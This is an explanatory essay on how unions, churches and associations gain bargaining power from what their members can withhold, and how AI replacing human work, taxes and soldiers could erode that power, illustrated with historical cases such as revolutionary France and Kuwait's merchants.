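# How unions, churches and associations could lose bargaining power as AI replaces human work and participation

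## How unions, churches and associations come to have influence

Unions, churches, charities and clubs have influence over governments and employers partly because their members supply things governments and employers need, such as work, taxes, soldiers and care for the poor. AI systems may come to supply much of this instead, which could weaken that influence.

Civil society consists of the organisations that people form or join outside the state, the firm and the family, though definitions vary. *Civil Society Under Threat* (2026), Michael Tanner's report for the American think tank FREOPP, includes families and excludes businesses. Tanner also mentions scholars at the Cato Institute who include businesses because nobody is forced to deal with them. An intermediary institution is a civil-society organisation that bargains with a government or employer on behalf of many people. Unions fit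 this definition, but most choirs do not because they don't bargain with anyone. Tanner notes that Montesquieu, writing in the eighteenth century, thought such institutions kept the state from becoming too powerful.

A group has bargaining power when it can win concessions because the other side would lose something if the group refused to cooperate. An association can flourish without this power, since it can have plenty of members and still have nothing that a minister or a manager needs. Brookings' *Is Civil Society Obsolete?* (1997) argued that civil society can never become obsolete, because people keep reinventing it, at work or online if no longer in the neighbourhood and the church. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow that the reinvented associations will have bargaining power.

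### What members can withhold

The things that institutions can deliver or hold back are fairly few.

- Work: unions representing nearly all of Guinea's workers went on strike in January 2007, after the president freed two jailed allies who faced corruption charges. Fick (2009), in *Not Just Collective Bargaining*, recounts that they struck again in February when he broke the first agreement, and stopped once he agreed to choose a prime minister from a list of five names that the unions had submitted.
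- Tax payments: the sociologist Charles Tilly, in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), describes unrest around Toulouse in 1793, when France was at war with much of Europe and people objected to new taxes for the army.
- Soldiers: in nearly all of southern France between 1798 and 1805, at least three conscripts in ten deserted or never reported for duty, according to figures that Tilly cites.
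- Welfare services: after an American flood or hurricane, much of the first food and shelter comes from groups such as the Red Cross and the Cajun Navy, a volunteer rescue organisation.
- Votes: a union leader who visits the labour minister has a constituency of citizens behind her, and the minister knows that she can mobilise them.
- Consent: the French revolutionaries turned priests into civil servants and demanded an oath accepting the new arrangement. Many priests refused it and went underground or into exile.

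Organisations can also depend on the governments they want to influence. By Tanner's figures, American non-profits with budgets above $1 million a year get roughly half their money from government, so a charity that threatened to close its shelters might be risking the money that pays its own staff.

### Why rulers bargain

Tilly traces ordinary people's rights against the state to the growth of armies. After about 1750, European armies and navies grew so large that rulers found mercenaries less attractive and turned to their own populations for troops and for the taxes to pay them. People resisted, sometimes by dragging their feet and sometimes by open rebellion. Rulers responded with force, persuasion and bargaining, and the struggle produced citizenship, a tie in which the state and the citizen have enforceable rights and obligations toward each other. His clearest example is the French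 constitutional change of 1792, which gave the vote to wage earners without property, largely on the ground that men liable for military service should help elect the government for which they risked their lives. It still excluded servants and women. Tilly (1985) had already argued more generally that popular resistance forced would-be power holders to concede protection and limits on their own conduct.

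In this account, money matters as much as manpower. Tilly proposed that binding consultation of citizens depends on extensive domestic taxation rather than revenue the state draws directly from exports.

The old French monarchy governed mostly through churches, guilds, provincial estates, town councils and nobles. The Revolution built a hierarchy of officials from the national legislature down to the local commune, so the government no longer had to work through these intermediaries. Many ordinary men gained rights as a result, but the intermediaries lost a role. Bureaucracy was an early example of a substitute, meaning anything that lets a government or employer do without the cooperation that an institution could withhold.

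The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Why We Need a New Theory of Government* (2006), describes most taxpayers' behaviour as quasi-voluntary compliance, which is "motivated by a willingness to cooperate but backed by coercion". People pay because they get something back and believe that others are paying too. They also know that those who do not pay can be punished. The Johan Skytte Prize's essay on Levi, *Why die for the state?* (2019), summarises the model in her earlier book *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988): rulers collect as much revenue as their relative bargaining power and transaction costs allow. In a later book, on conscription, Levi argued that consent depends on the fairness of both the government and other citizens.

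A government can rule without its subjects' consent, but it then has to watch them, wall them in or buy them off, and it is never really secure. Consent is valuable partly because coercion is expensive, so it would lose value if coercion became cheaper. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, which draws on Levi's 1988 book, likewise predicts that rulers will provide few public goods and rely more on force where taxpayers and other groups have few resources to bargain with.

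Deborah Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues instead that representation began where rulers were strong enough to tax their most powerful subjects, not where subjects bargained by withholding taxes. Her main case is medieval England. Kings there ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to commit their communities. The communities had to pay for this, and a knight's expenses could be double the daily wage for military service. Great lords had to attend as well, and failing to appear at the king's court marked a man as a rebel. Because the crown could tax even its most powerful subjects, they had a reason to act together and, in time, to limit its power. In France, local groups had enough autonomy to bargain hard and resist the king's demands, and no national system of representation took hold.

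This objection seems serious for the origin of parliaments, since the English crown was strong before Parliament existed. It is weaker against the claim about influence, because Boucoyannis allows that bargaining may be decisive at later stages, when existing institutions extend rights to new groups, and modern unions and mass associations belong to those stages. Her own explanation also depends on revenue, since nobles who paid no tax had little incentive to keep a parliament going. A state that no longer needed to tax would therefore be a worry on her account as well as on Tilly's.

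Levi also cautions that "bargaining" is a good description of a union and an employer negotiating a contract, but an "awkward and insensitive" one of relations between untouchables and higher castes in India before independence. People can supply a great deal that others need and still be unable to withhold it.

### Position and organisation

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished two kinds of workers' power. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economy, either because labour is scarce or because a particular group holds a strategic location in a key industry. Beverly Silver calls the power that comes from scarcity "marketplace" power, according to a summary by the socialist group rs21. Associational power comes from organising, mainly in unions and parties but also in works councils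 and sometimes in community groups.

Workers can lose the means of refusing work together even while employers still need them, as happened in Germany in 1933. Fick recounts that by 2 May, three months after Hitler became chancellor, the Nazis had removed the leaders of the free trade unions and taken over the organisations. German industry needed its workers as much that week as it had the week before.

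Wright's main thesis is that employers do worse at first as workers' organisations grow stronger, but start to benefit once that strength passes some threshold. A strong union can deliver what unorganised workers cannot, such as training schemes or a readiness to accept new technology in exchange for job security. He offers this as a theoretical model with illustrations and does not test it systematically. If it is right, some employers put up with unions for these benefits as well as for fear of a strike, and a substitute could remove that reason too. Wright notes that when the benefits to employers erode, workers' power may decline with them.

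People predicted that economic change would end organised labour long before the current predictions about AI. Silver (2003) opens with several of these earlier predictions, including Aristide Zolberg's 1995 statement that the workers who had won the "rights of labor" were "rapidly disappearing".

### A simple model

A toy calculation shows how need, organisation and substitutes fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that the members' cooperation is worth V a day to an employer or government, over and above what it pays them. A share p of the members follow a call to refuse, and a substitute can replace a share s of what those members contributed. Then

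daily loss = p(1 − s)V

Suppose V is $10 million a day and p is 0.8. If the substitute can replace only a tenth of the contribution (s = 0.1), refusal costs the other side 0.8 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $7.2 million a day. If it can replace nine tenths (s = 0.9), refusal costs $0.8 million a day, a ninth as much, even though the members are just as united.

Refusing also hurts the members, who lose wages in a strike and may suffer much worse when the other side is a state. In April 1793, an armed crowd in Seysses, a village near Toulouse, protested against military recruitment. The council of the département ordered in at least two hundred National Guards to search for weapons and arrest the instigators, all at the villagers' expense.

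Suppose the strikers together give up $2 million a day and have $20 million to live on, so they can last ten days, while the employer can absorb losses of $36 million. The employer lasts only five days at s = 0.1 and gives in first, but at s = 0.9 it lasts 45 days and outlasts the strikers. Both sides last equally long at s = 0.55. The substitute could therefore improve from s = 0.1 to s = 0.5 without changing who wins, and a small further improvement would then reverse the result. Real disputes are less clear-cut, and most would settle before either side ran out of money, but the terms of a settlement depend on who could have held out longer.

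A rise in s can lower p, because members who expect to lose are less likely to walk out. The other side can also lower p directly. In the Polish strikes of summer 1980, the government bought off most of the strikers with promises of higher wages. It tried the same at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and failed. According to Fick, the workers there stayed out in solidarity with strikers elsewhere whose demands the government had not met. Their first demands were for independent unions and the right to strike, and they also called for freedom of expression and the release of political prisoners.

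### Bottlenecks

The formula treats each member's contribution as a separate part of V, so replacing half the contributions halves the loss. But a lot of work can't be divided this way, because some tasks are bottlenecks. So much other activity depends on these tasks that a few people can halt the whole operation if they stop doing them.

Suppose that the same $10 million a day comes from ten tasks in sequence, with a hundred workers on each, and that nothing can be sold until all ten are complete. The employer then automates nine of them. Machines have replaced 90 per cent of the jobs, but s, the share of output that would survive if the last hundred workers all walked out, is still zero. If p is 0.8 and the twenty workers who stay produce a fifth of the usual output, the loss is $8 million a day.

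The hundred remaining workers may have more bargaining power than the original thousand did. They are easier to organise, and a strike fund built up by a thousand people will last them ten times as long. If automation has raised output, V is also larger. But once the employer automates the tenth task, s jumps to nearly 1 and they lose their power all at once.

This gives the other nine hundred little reason for comfort. The hundred bargain for themselves, and an employer can afford to pay a hundred people very well to keep them at work. Workers who have already left benefit from that leverage only if their union secured something for them before they went. The employer may also find a hundred outside replacements more easily than a thousand. Wright's "strategic location" gives power to whoever occupies it, and they may be a small part of the membership that an institution once represented.

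### What the model omits

Some influence does not depend on the threat of refusal, most obviously influence that comes from law. *Structural Labor Rights* (Hafiz, 2021) describes American labour law as an attempt to ensure equal bargaining power between workers and employers. A union's position therefore rests partly on statute, and not only on the damage a strike would do. Legal rights can outlast the strength that won them, but legislators can also repeal those rights.

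Moral authority is harder to quantify. A substitute works only if the people who are supposed to use it accept it. The French revolutionary state had other priests on its payroll to replace those who refused its oath. If staffing the parishes had been all that mattered, s would have been close to 1. But the new state church split the population, and priests in hiding often kept in touch with loyal followers.

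Associations also gain influence from what they know. Tanner quotes the Brookings Institution's description of civil society as a source of information for both citizens and government, and an official who wants to find out whether a benefit reaches its intended recipients may do best to ask a local charity. Information only partly fits the model, because an institution could in principle refuse to share it, but a government could find another way to get it. Friendship with officials fits less well. Union leaders routinely deal with labour ministries, and a minister may keep taking calls from a leader she has known for years, whatever has happened to the union's membership.

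A habit of consulting the same people can also turn into a right. Medieval English kings chose which lords to summon to Parliament, and no lord had a right to attend. From the 1300s, Boucoyannis writes, kings tended to summon the same families, and by the seventeenth century attendance had become a right.

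## The argument that AI will end the need for people's cooperation

Several writers have argued that AI could make governments and employers need people's cooperation far less, even if nobody set out to weaken unions or churches.

The argument starts from the history of democracy, which has been the exception for most of the time that states have existed. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why democracy spread when it did. Much of that research suggests that sharing power served the interests of people who already had it. One reason, as Tilly had argued, was the need for soldiers. Industrialists who needed educated workers also had a reason to accept tax-funded schools, although any one factory owner gained little from schooling that took decades to pay off. The rich had less to fear from voters once they held their wealth in forms they could move abroad, because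 taxing them too heavily would drive the money away.

Von Knebel thinks AI could undo much of this. Governments may stop needing mass armies or a large educated workforce, which would give them less reason to share power. Even if everyone kept their jobs, AI could harm democracy by helping autocrats process information, favouring whoever has the fewest scruples about using it, protecting rulers against coups and increasing inequality.

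The "intelligence curse" thesis makes a similar point about money by comparing AI to oil. A government that lives on oil gains little revenue by building schools or running honest courts, and some oil states, though not all, have badly neglected their people. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would gain equally little by investing in people, as would a company whose AI systems did all its work. Supporters of the thesis expect AI to be worse than oil in one respect, because it keeps improving, while oil runs out and so gives even a neglectful ruler some reason to prepare for an economy in which people work.

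### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most general version of the argument. They are concerned less with a sudden takeover by AI than with a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI where people used to work. Their case consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
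2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward behaviour that is bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
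5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can cause failures elsewhere. A company can use its wealth to change regulation, for example, and then use the new rules to become wealthier.
6. If several systems fail together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim matters most for unions and churches. Kulveit and colleagues count votes, boycotts and strikes as explicit ways of steering society, because people use them on purpose. People also steer society implicitly, because firms and governments depend on their work. A customer can buy coffee without anyone voting for it, because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. A government that wants skilled workers will build schools even where parents can't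 vote it out. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence is larger than the explicit kind, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

A strike involves both explicit and implicit influence. Workers strike deliberately, but the strike works only because the employer depends on them. The same is true of a tax revolt or a church's threat to close its hospitals. Intermediary institutions largely serve to turn implicit influence into explicit demands. If the dependence disappears, their members can still refuse to cooperate, but refusing no longer gives them bargaining power.

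This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision to lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. Employers also have to pay people a minimum wage, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, but have few such obligations for AI systems. Unions fought for many of these rules, some of which now make AI look cheaper than workers. Families and firms may also stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

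People could lose influence without becoming poor. In a mild version of the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy booms and people live well on investments or government payments, but they have less and less say in what the economy produces. A union or church in that future might have comfortable members and plenty of money but nothing to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a harsher version, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities.

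### Taxes, security forces and law

Kulveit and colleagues trace the government's dependence on its citizens through taxes, the security forces and the legal system.

Most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, so they benefit from keeping citizens productive. If AI systems did much of the work, much of the revenue would come from AI profits. Tilly's condition for consulting citizens is that the state depends on domestic taxation. That condition might still technically hold, since AI companies can be domestic taxpayers, but the government would then need the consent of a few companies rather than millions of households.

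Soldiers and police officers restrain a government in ways that machines would not. A government whose soldiers come from the population can't treat that population too badly, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. The forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that when a government needs fewer people for surveillance, policing and war, fewer people can stop it by refusing.

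The essay cites a 2019 index by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, according to *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021). Boix, a political scientist, explains that surveillance is useful to dictators because they don't know who sincerely supports them. If they don't know who is organising against them either, they have to punish people indiscriminately, which is expensive and makes new enemies. With better information, they can act early against a few people. The council that had Seysses searched for the instigators of a protest would have had far less trouble if it had known who had been talking to whom.

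When coercion is easier, the consent that institutions can deliver is less valuable. A congregation or union branch may also be easier to watch than the same number of unorganised people, because it meets regularly and keeps lists of its members.

Replacing the soldiers and police themselves looks harder. Von Knebel doubts that drones will entirely replace people in the armed forces in the near term. The forum essay notes that autonomous forces would still need supply chains and maintenance, so technicians could still refuse to cooperate. Autonomous weapons may also spread to groups outside the state, which could make a revolt more dangerous to a government.

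It is also unclear how much governments ever conceded out of fear of armed citizens. Von Knebel finds little correlation across countries between gun ownership and democracy. Libyans owned about 15 guns per hundred people under Gaddafi and still needed NATO's air forces to remove him. But unions and churches seldom threaten anyone with guns. Peaceful crowds have usually relied on the reluctance of police and soldiers to shoot them, and automating the police and army would remove that reluctance.

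The argument seems weaker when applied to law. People write, interpret and enforce laws, and they can use their judgement at each stage. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to draft more legislation and perhaps to decide cases, which could leave people unable to understand or challenge the law without AI's help. But a union could use AI to read a statute as easily as a government could use it to write one. Governments can also repeal labour rights without AI, which is probably a greater danger to unions.

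### The argument applied to unions, churches and associations

None of these texts is mainly about intermediary institutions. Kulveit and colleagues mention "unions losing leverage" as one of several examples, and the forum essay covers strikes in slightly more detail. Applied to these institutions, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Governments and employers make concessions to intermediary institutions partly because the members could withhold something valuable. Kulveit and colleagues state this about citizens in general. Wright had made the case for unions, and the extension to churches and associations is an inference.
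2. AI will become able to do most of the work that people do, and for less money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI has this potential, while von Knebel mostly asks what would follow if it did.
3. Employers and governments will actually replace people with AI, because those that hold back will fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues state this.
4. Governments will also need less from people in taxes, military service and voluntary compliance. Kulveit and colleagues state this too, and von Knebel states it for military service. It is an inference that governments will need less help from churches and charities in caring for the poor.
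5. A strike, a tax revolt or a closed food bank will then cost the other side little. The forum essay states this for strikes, and the rest is an inference.
6. Law, votes, moral authority and information will not give institutions enough influence to make up for the loss. Kulveit and colleagues argue something similar about votes. For the other sources of influence it is an inference.
7. Intermediary institutions will therefore lose most of their influence, even if they keep their members. This conclusion is an inference.

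The middle premises together predict that s, the share of members' contributions that a substitute can replace, will approach 1 for nearly everything members supply. Bottlenecks make this condition hard to meet. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines take over the last ones. If that is right, some unions could win excellent contracts for several years while the argument was coming true, and people would reasonably take those contracts as evidence against it.

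The sixth premise has the least support, because nothing in the argument about automation explains why a bishop, for example, would lose moral authority.

### What AI can do and what employers have replaced

The second premise looks much more plausible than it did when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless AI developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so capable that an AI company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

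The group's biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Some of the group's simpler methods, which extend trends in how much AI speeds up or automates research at AI companies, give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

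The same group has overestimated the speed of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, the general public and AI specialists had all underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

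Whether employers will then replace people is a separate matter. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, expert forecasters and members of the public about both the technology and its effects on the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, with 69 economists among the respondents. The typical respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* they also expected only a small fall in labour force participation, about what an ageing population would produce anyway. (Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.)

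Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the economists' forecasts for 2050.

| AI progress | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 55.0% |

The labour force participation rate in 2025 was 62.6 per cent. The economists were unsure about the rapid case, with 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of 45.5 and 61.0 per cent. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that they also expected unemployment of 6 per cent in that case, compared with about 4 per cent in 2025. These forecasts imply that about 52 of every 100 adults would still have a job in 2050, down from about 60, which would be a large change but nowhere near the end of human work. Wladawsky-Berger also reports that the economists expected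 the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 per cent of wealth by then, up from 71 per cent.

These forecasts are probably the best evidence against the third premise. They are hard to dismiss on the grounds that forecasters have often underestimated AI, because the economists were answering a question that already assumed rapid progress. They may expect employers to adopt AI slowly, or people to keep many tasks. But all their experience comes from technologies that took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the calculator, which did the arithmetic but still needed someone who knew what to calculate. If AI can do both, experience with earlier machines may be a poor guide.

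The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, is a better measure than employment of how much an economy depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, but Boix cites research showing that it fell from about 64 per cent in the post-war decades to 58 per cent from the mid-1980s onwards. He also cites research that found a fall of five percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. Union membership in the United States fell from a third of workers after the Second World War to about a tenth. Weaker unions may have lowered the labour share, or both declines may have had the same cause. Either way, the labour share would have to fall much further to match Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which it tends toward zero.

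American employers still seemed to need people at the end of 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. But unemployment was only 4.0 per cent, because people were leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. An economist Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers could find few idle people to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Hourly wages rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose about 3.7 per cent, so real pay fell even though workers were scarce.

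None of this counts strongly against the argument, which is a prediction about what will happen once AI can do most work, and employers could take years to reorganise around a new technology. AI companies are further along in doing so. Anthropic has published a chart of how its research and development tasks have moved between levels of automation, and Lifland and colleagues extended the trend to estimate when the company would no longer need its human researchers.

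Physical work is likely to last longer than desk work. An AI that could do any white-collar job would still need a capable robot to load a ship or lift a patient. This reverses an earlier expectation. Boix, writing in 2021, relied on a 2017 study that rated transport, factory and office-support jobs as high risk and work involving new ideas as fairly safe. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass researchers within about a year. In the November figures, health care, manufacturing and construction together added 38,000 jobs, and Rainey attributes some of the manufacturing growth to investment in AI. One month's figures prove very little, but data centres do need workers to build them.

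So unions of electricians, nurses or dockworkers may keep their bargaining power for some time after unions of clerks and programmers have lost theirs. But they might not keep all of it, because people who lose desk jobs would look for other work, and many could learn to wire a building. Electricians would then be less scarce, even if no robot could do their work.

### Votes and protections

One objection is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. If AI put most people out of work, they would be a majority with a strong common interest. Governments already court pensioners, who have stopped working. Boix describes elections as a mechanism that restores balance. In his account, politicians who fear losing respond to an economic shock with retraining, transfers or limits on the technology, which gives voters a reason to keep supporting democracy. He considers a full democratic crisis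 in a rich country unlikely, partly for this reason.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Ministers would take advice from AI on which laws to pass and how to write them. As people contributed less, a government would lose less by ignoring them or cutting back their civil liberties. Boix also worries about campaign money. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent by 2012. Unions gave roughly as much as those households in the 1980s, but a quarter as much by 2012. Businesses may also become less willing to pay for schools and health care, which they supported in the twentieth century partly because they needed trained and healthy workers.

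The figures on donations suggest that the influence of votes depends indirectly on work. Unions have paid for campaigns with dues that came from wages, and they have persuaded members to turn out. Without wages, people would keep their votes but lose some of the organisations that made those votes effective. Still, the right to vote does not depend on work, so a majority without work could replace a government that neglected it, as long as officials count the votes honestly and losing governments leave office. A government that controlled automated security forces might decide not to leave, so the objection depends on answering the argument about soldiers and police.

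People could also use the power they have now to secure protections for later, such as laws requiring human oversight of important decisions, constitutional rights, or union contracts that govern automation. Kulveit and colleagues recommend some such measures, including a tax on AI revenue, but expect those that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get around it, and a country that restrains AI alone may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also think redistribution could backfire, because if most people live on government payments, they depend far more on a government that has less need of them.

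This reply is strong against promises that a government can quietly reduce each year, but weaker against protections that give people something of their own to defend. Boix suggests that, in a future with too few jobs, the state might grant every person some capital at birth, providing an income that would not depend on a job or the next budget. But even property may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution while still owning their land. Timing also matters, because legislatures could pass many protections in thirty years but few if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027.

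### Wealth

Rich democracies have been very stable. Boix counts 69 times that a democracy became a dictatorship between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with an income per head below $2,500, and a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. About a dozen happened above $5,000, and none above $10,000. If AI makes rich countries even richer, their democracies should be safe. Boix argues that rich people who already have plenty care less about losing some of it in tax, so they would rather pay than overthrow the government. He also cites research finding that inequality stops threatening democracy once a country is highly developed.

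But every rich democracy on Boix's list needed most of its people to work. Boix writes that business in the twentieth century benefited from a well-trained, healthy labour force, and that this helped democracy and capitalism to support each other. If wealth protected democracy partly because wealthy economies depended on skilled workers, their record is little guide to one that doesn't need them. Oil states come closest to such an economy, and von Knebel notes that the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian while growing rich. Von Knebel also cites research in which development made democracies less likely to start declining but did not protect them once the decline had begun.

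Boix and von Knebel disagree about whether AI will create wealth that owners can easily move abroad. This matters because owners who can move their wealth have less to fear from voters, so they tolerate democracy more easily. Boix expects AI to have this effect because people can use digital know-how anywhere. Von Knebel thinks computing power and data may be more like oil, which stays where it is and is worth fighting over. Each seems partly right, since owners can send a trained model abroad in a few hours but can't do the same with a data centre.

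Wealth may protect democracy in rich countries, but Boix is much more pessimistic about poorer ones, many of which industrialised by offering cheap labour to foreign companies. Once robots do that work, companies could instead build their factories near their customers in rich countries. A poor country might then lose its export jobs without gaining any AI companies to tax. Its government would still depend on its people for revenue, but they would have less income to tax, and its unions would have fewer factories to shut down.

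### Work that people keep

People may also keep doing some tasks because others want a person to do them, or because they want to do them themselves. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. More than half of workers said they would leave their jobs if guaranteed the same income, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of their pay. Among people who value their jobs mainly for the work itself, 57 per cent would turn to volunteering or caring for others.

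More volunteers would greatly help churches and charities that are short of them, but would add much less to their bargaining power. That power depends on how much others need people's work, and Jacobs measured only how much people want to work. A charity that threatened to withdraw ten thousand new volunteers would have leverage only if a government would notice their absence.

A stronger form of the objection is that people will still want some work done by humans. Most parents would probably want a person to teach their children, however good the software was. But if most families have lost their earnings, they can't pay a teacher, and the government has less reason to fund schools once it no longer needs educated workers. The parents' preference therefore protects the teacher's job only if they still have money or political influence, and according to the argument they will lose both.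 If elections still work, parents can vote for schools that the economy doesn't need, and the teachers' union would keep much of its strength.

### Dependence on AI companies

Governments might also come to depend on AI companies instead of on people's cooperation. If these companies supplied most of the revenue, ran the administration and equipped the army, they could withhold far more than any union could. A government would then need allies, and might look for them among its own citizens. Medieval kings found the towns useful against the great lords, and a minister who wanted to regulate an AI company might similarly welcome the support of large organisations.

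The government and the companies are just as likely to settle matters between themselves. AI companies that paid most of the taxes could act together to limit the government's power, as the English lords in Boucoyannis's account did, and they would do so on behalf of their owners. Competition among several AI companies would make any one of them easier to replace, which would strengthen the government, though not necessarily anyone else.

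For now, AI companies depend on people too. Von Knebel describes human talent as a bottleneck in AI development, so a union of AI researchers could in principle be one of the most powerful in history, even with only a few thousand members. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast is right, that union would have about a year to call an effective strike. The electricians who connect the data centres would probably keep their bargaining power for longer.

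## Kuwait's merchants before and after oil

Before Kuwait had oil revenue, its rulers depended on a small group of merchants for money. The merchants were well organised and had already forced one ruler to back down. Their later history is therefore a useful test of what happens to a group's influence when a government stops needing what the group supplies.

Rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, such as an oil field, and takes little labour to earn. A rentier state lives largely on rents, usually from abroad, rather than on taxes. Nosova (2016), in *The merchant elite and parliamentary politics in Kuwait*, credits the idea to Hossein Mahdavy, who applied it to Iran in 1970. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani made it the usual way of thinking about the Gulf states. They defined a rentier state as one where rent from abroad is the main source of income and only a minority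 of the population helps to produce it. The government receives most of the money and hands it out. Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, mentions earlier rentier states that lived on gold or bat guano instead of oil.

Rentier-state theory predicts that such a government will have little reason to consult its people, because it doesn't need their taxes. Luciani thought the people would not press very hard for a parliament either, since anyone who wanted a larger share of the money would do better to get close to the ruler. The Gulf states also brought in foreigners to do much of the work outside the oil industry. That left citizens with little to gain from a strike, and the foreigners' position was too insecure for them to attempt one. Oil replaced the citizens' taxes and migrants replaced their labour. The "intelligence curse" thesis predicts that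 AI will replace both.

### A ruler who needed merchants

In the mid-eighteenth century, Kuwait's leading families chose one family, the Al Sabah, to manage the town's affairs. Some historians think they chose the Al Sabah because the family was poor and had no business to neglect. The ruler lived on customs duties, taxes and loans from the merchants, and he had to consult the heads of the main merchant families even about war and peace. An official of the Dutch East India Company described the system in 1756 as "an oligarchy of heads of families".

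The merchants also controlled the pearl industry, which employed much of the town. A merchant who objected to the ruler's policy could move to another port with his divers, and the ruler would lose the revenue from all of them. The ruler had no substitute for that revenue, so a handful of merchants could do him serious harm.

Nosova describes how three of them did so in 1909. The ruler, Sheikh Mubarak, had signed a treaty with Britain ten years earlier. British money and protection had made him less dependent on the merchants, and he stopped consulting them. Between 1905 and 1908 he raised customs duties several times and made all trade pass through new warehouses, where merchants had to pay him personally. Hilal al-Mutairi, Ibrahim al-Mudhaf and Shamlan al-Saif, all prominent in the pearl trade, left for Qatar and Bahrain. Mubarak cancelled the new taxes and wrote to the three men himself,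 asking them to come back.

British support seems to have made Mubarak confident enough to provoke the merchants, but he still needed them. Their strength in this dispute came largely from other people's work. A union's leaders also depend on other people's work, but the members can usually vote them out. The divers couldn't vote out the merchants, and in the 1920s they went on strike against the shipowners.

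The merchants did not use this tactic again. Japanese cultured pearls ruined the pearl trade in the 1920s, and a Saudi embargo and the Great Depression made things worse. By then, a threat to take the pearl divers elsewhere would have been much less frightening. The merchants instead asked for a formal share in government. When the ruler died in 1921, they set up a council, and his successor, Sheikh Ahmad, promised to follow its advice. The council lasted two months. Alebrahim (2021) explains in *The Balancing Powers in Kuwait in the 1938 Majlis Movement* that the sheikh ended it by not attending its meetings.

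### The council of 1938

In 1934 Sheikh Ahmad signed an oil concession and began to receive regular payments, although commercial production did not start until 1946. According to Nosova, he kept up to 80 per cent of the oil money and left only 10 per cent for the rest of his family. Some of his relatives therefore sided with the merchants, who had been getting poorer while he got richer.

Other Kuwaitis had grievances too. In 1937 the authorities arrested and badly beat Muhammad al-Barrak, a popular taxi driver who had criticised them in the streets, and taxi drivers went on strike. Early in 1938 a group of merchants founded the National Bloc, which attacked the government in Iraqi newspapers and then demanded an elected legislature. Britain's political agent in Kuwait also pressed the sheikh to give more attention to his people, and the sheikh agreed to an election.

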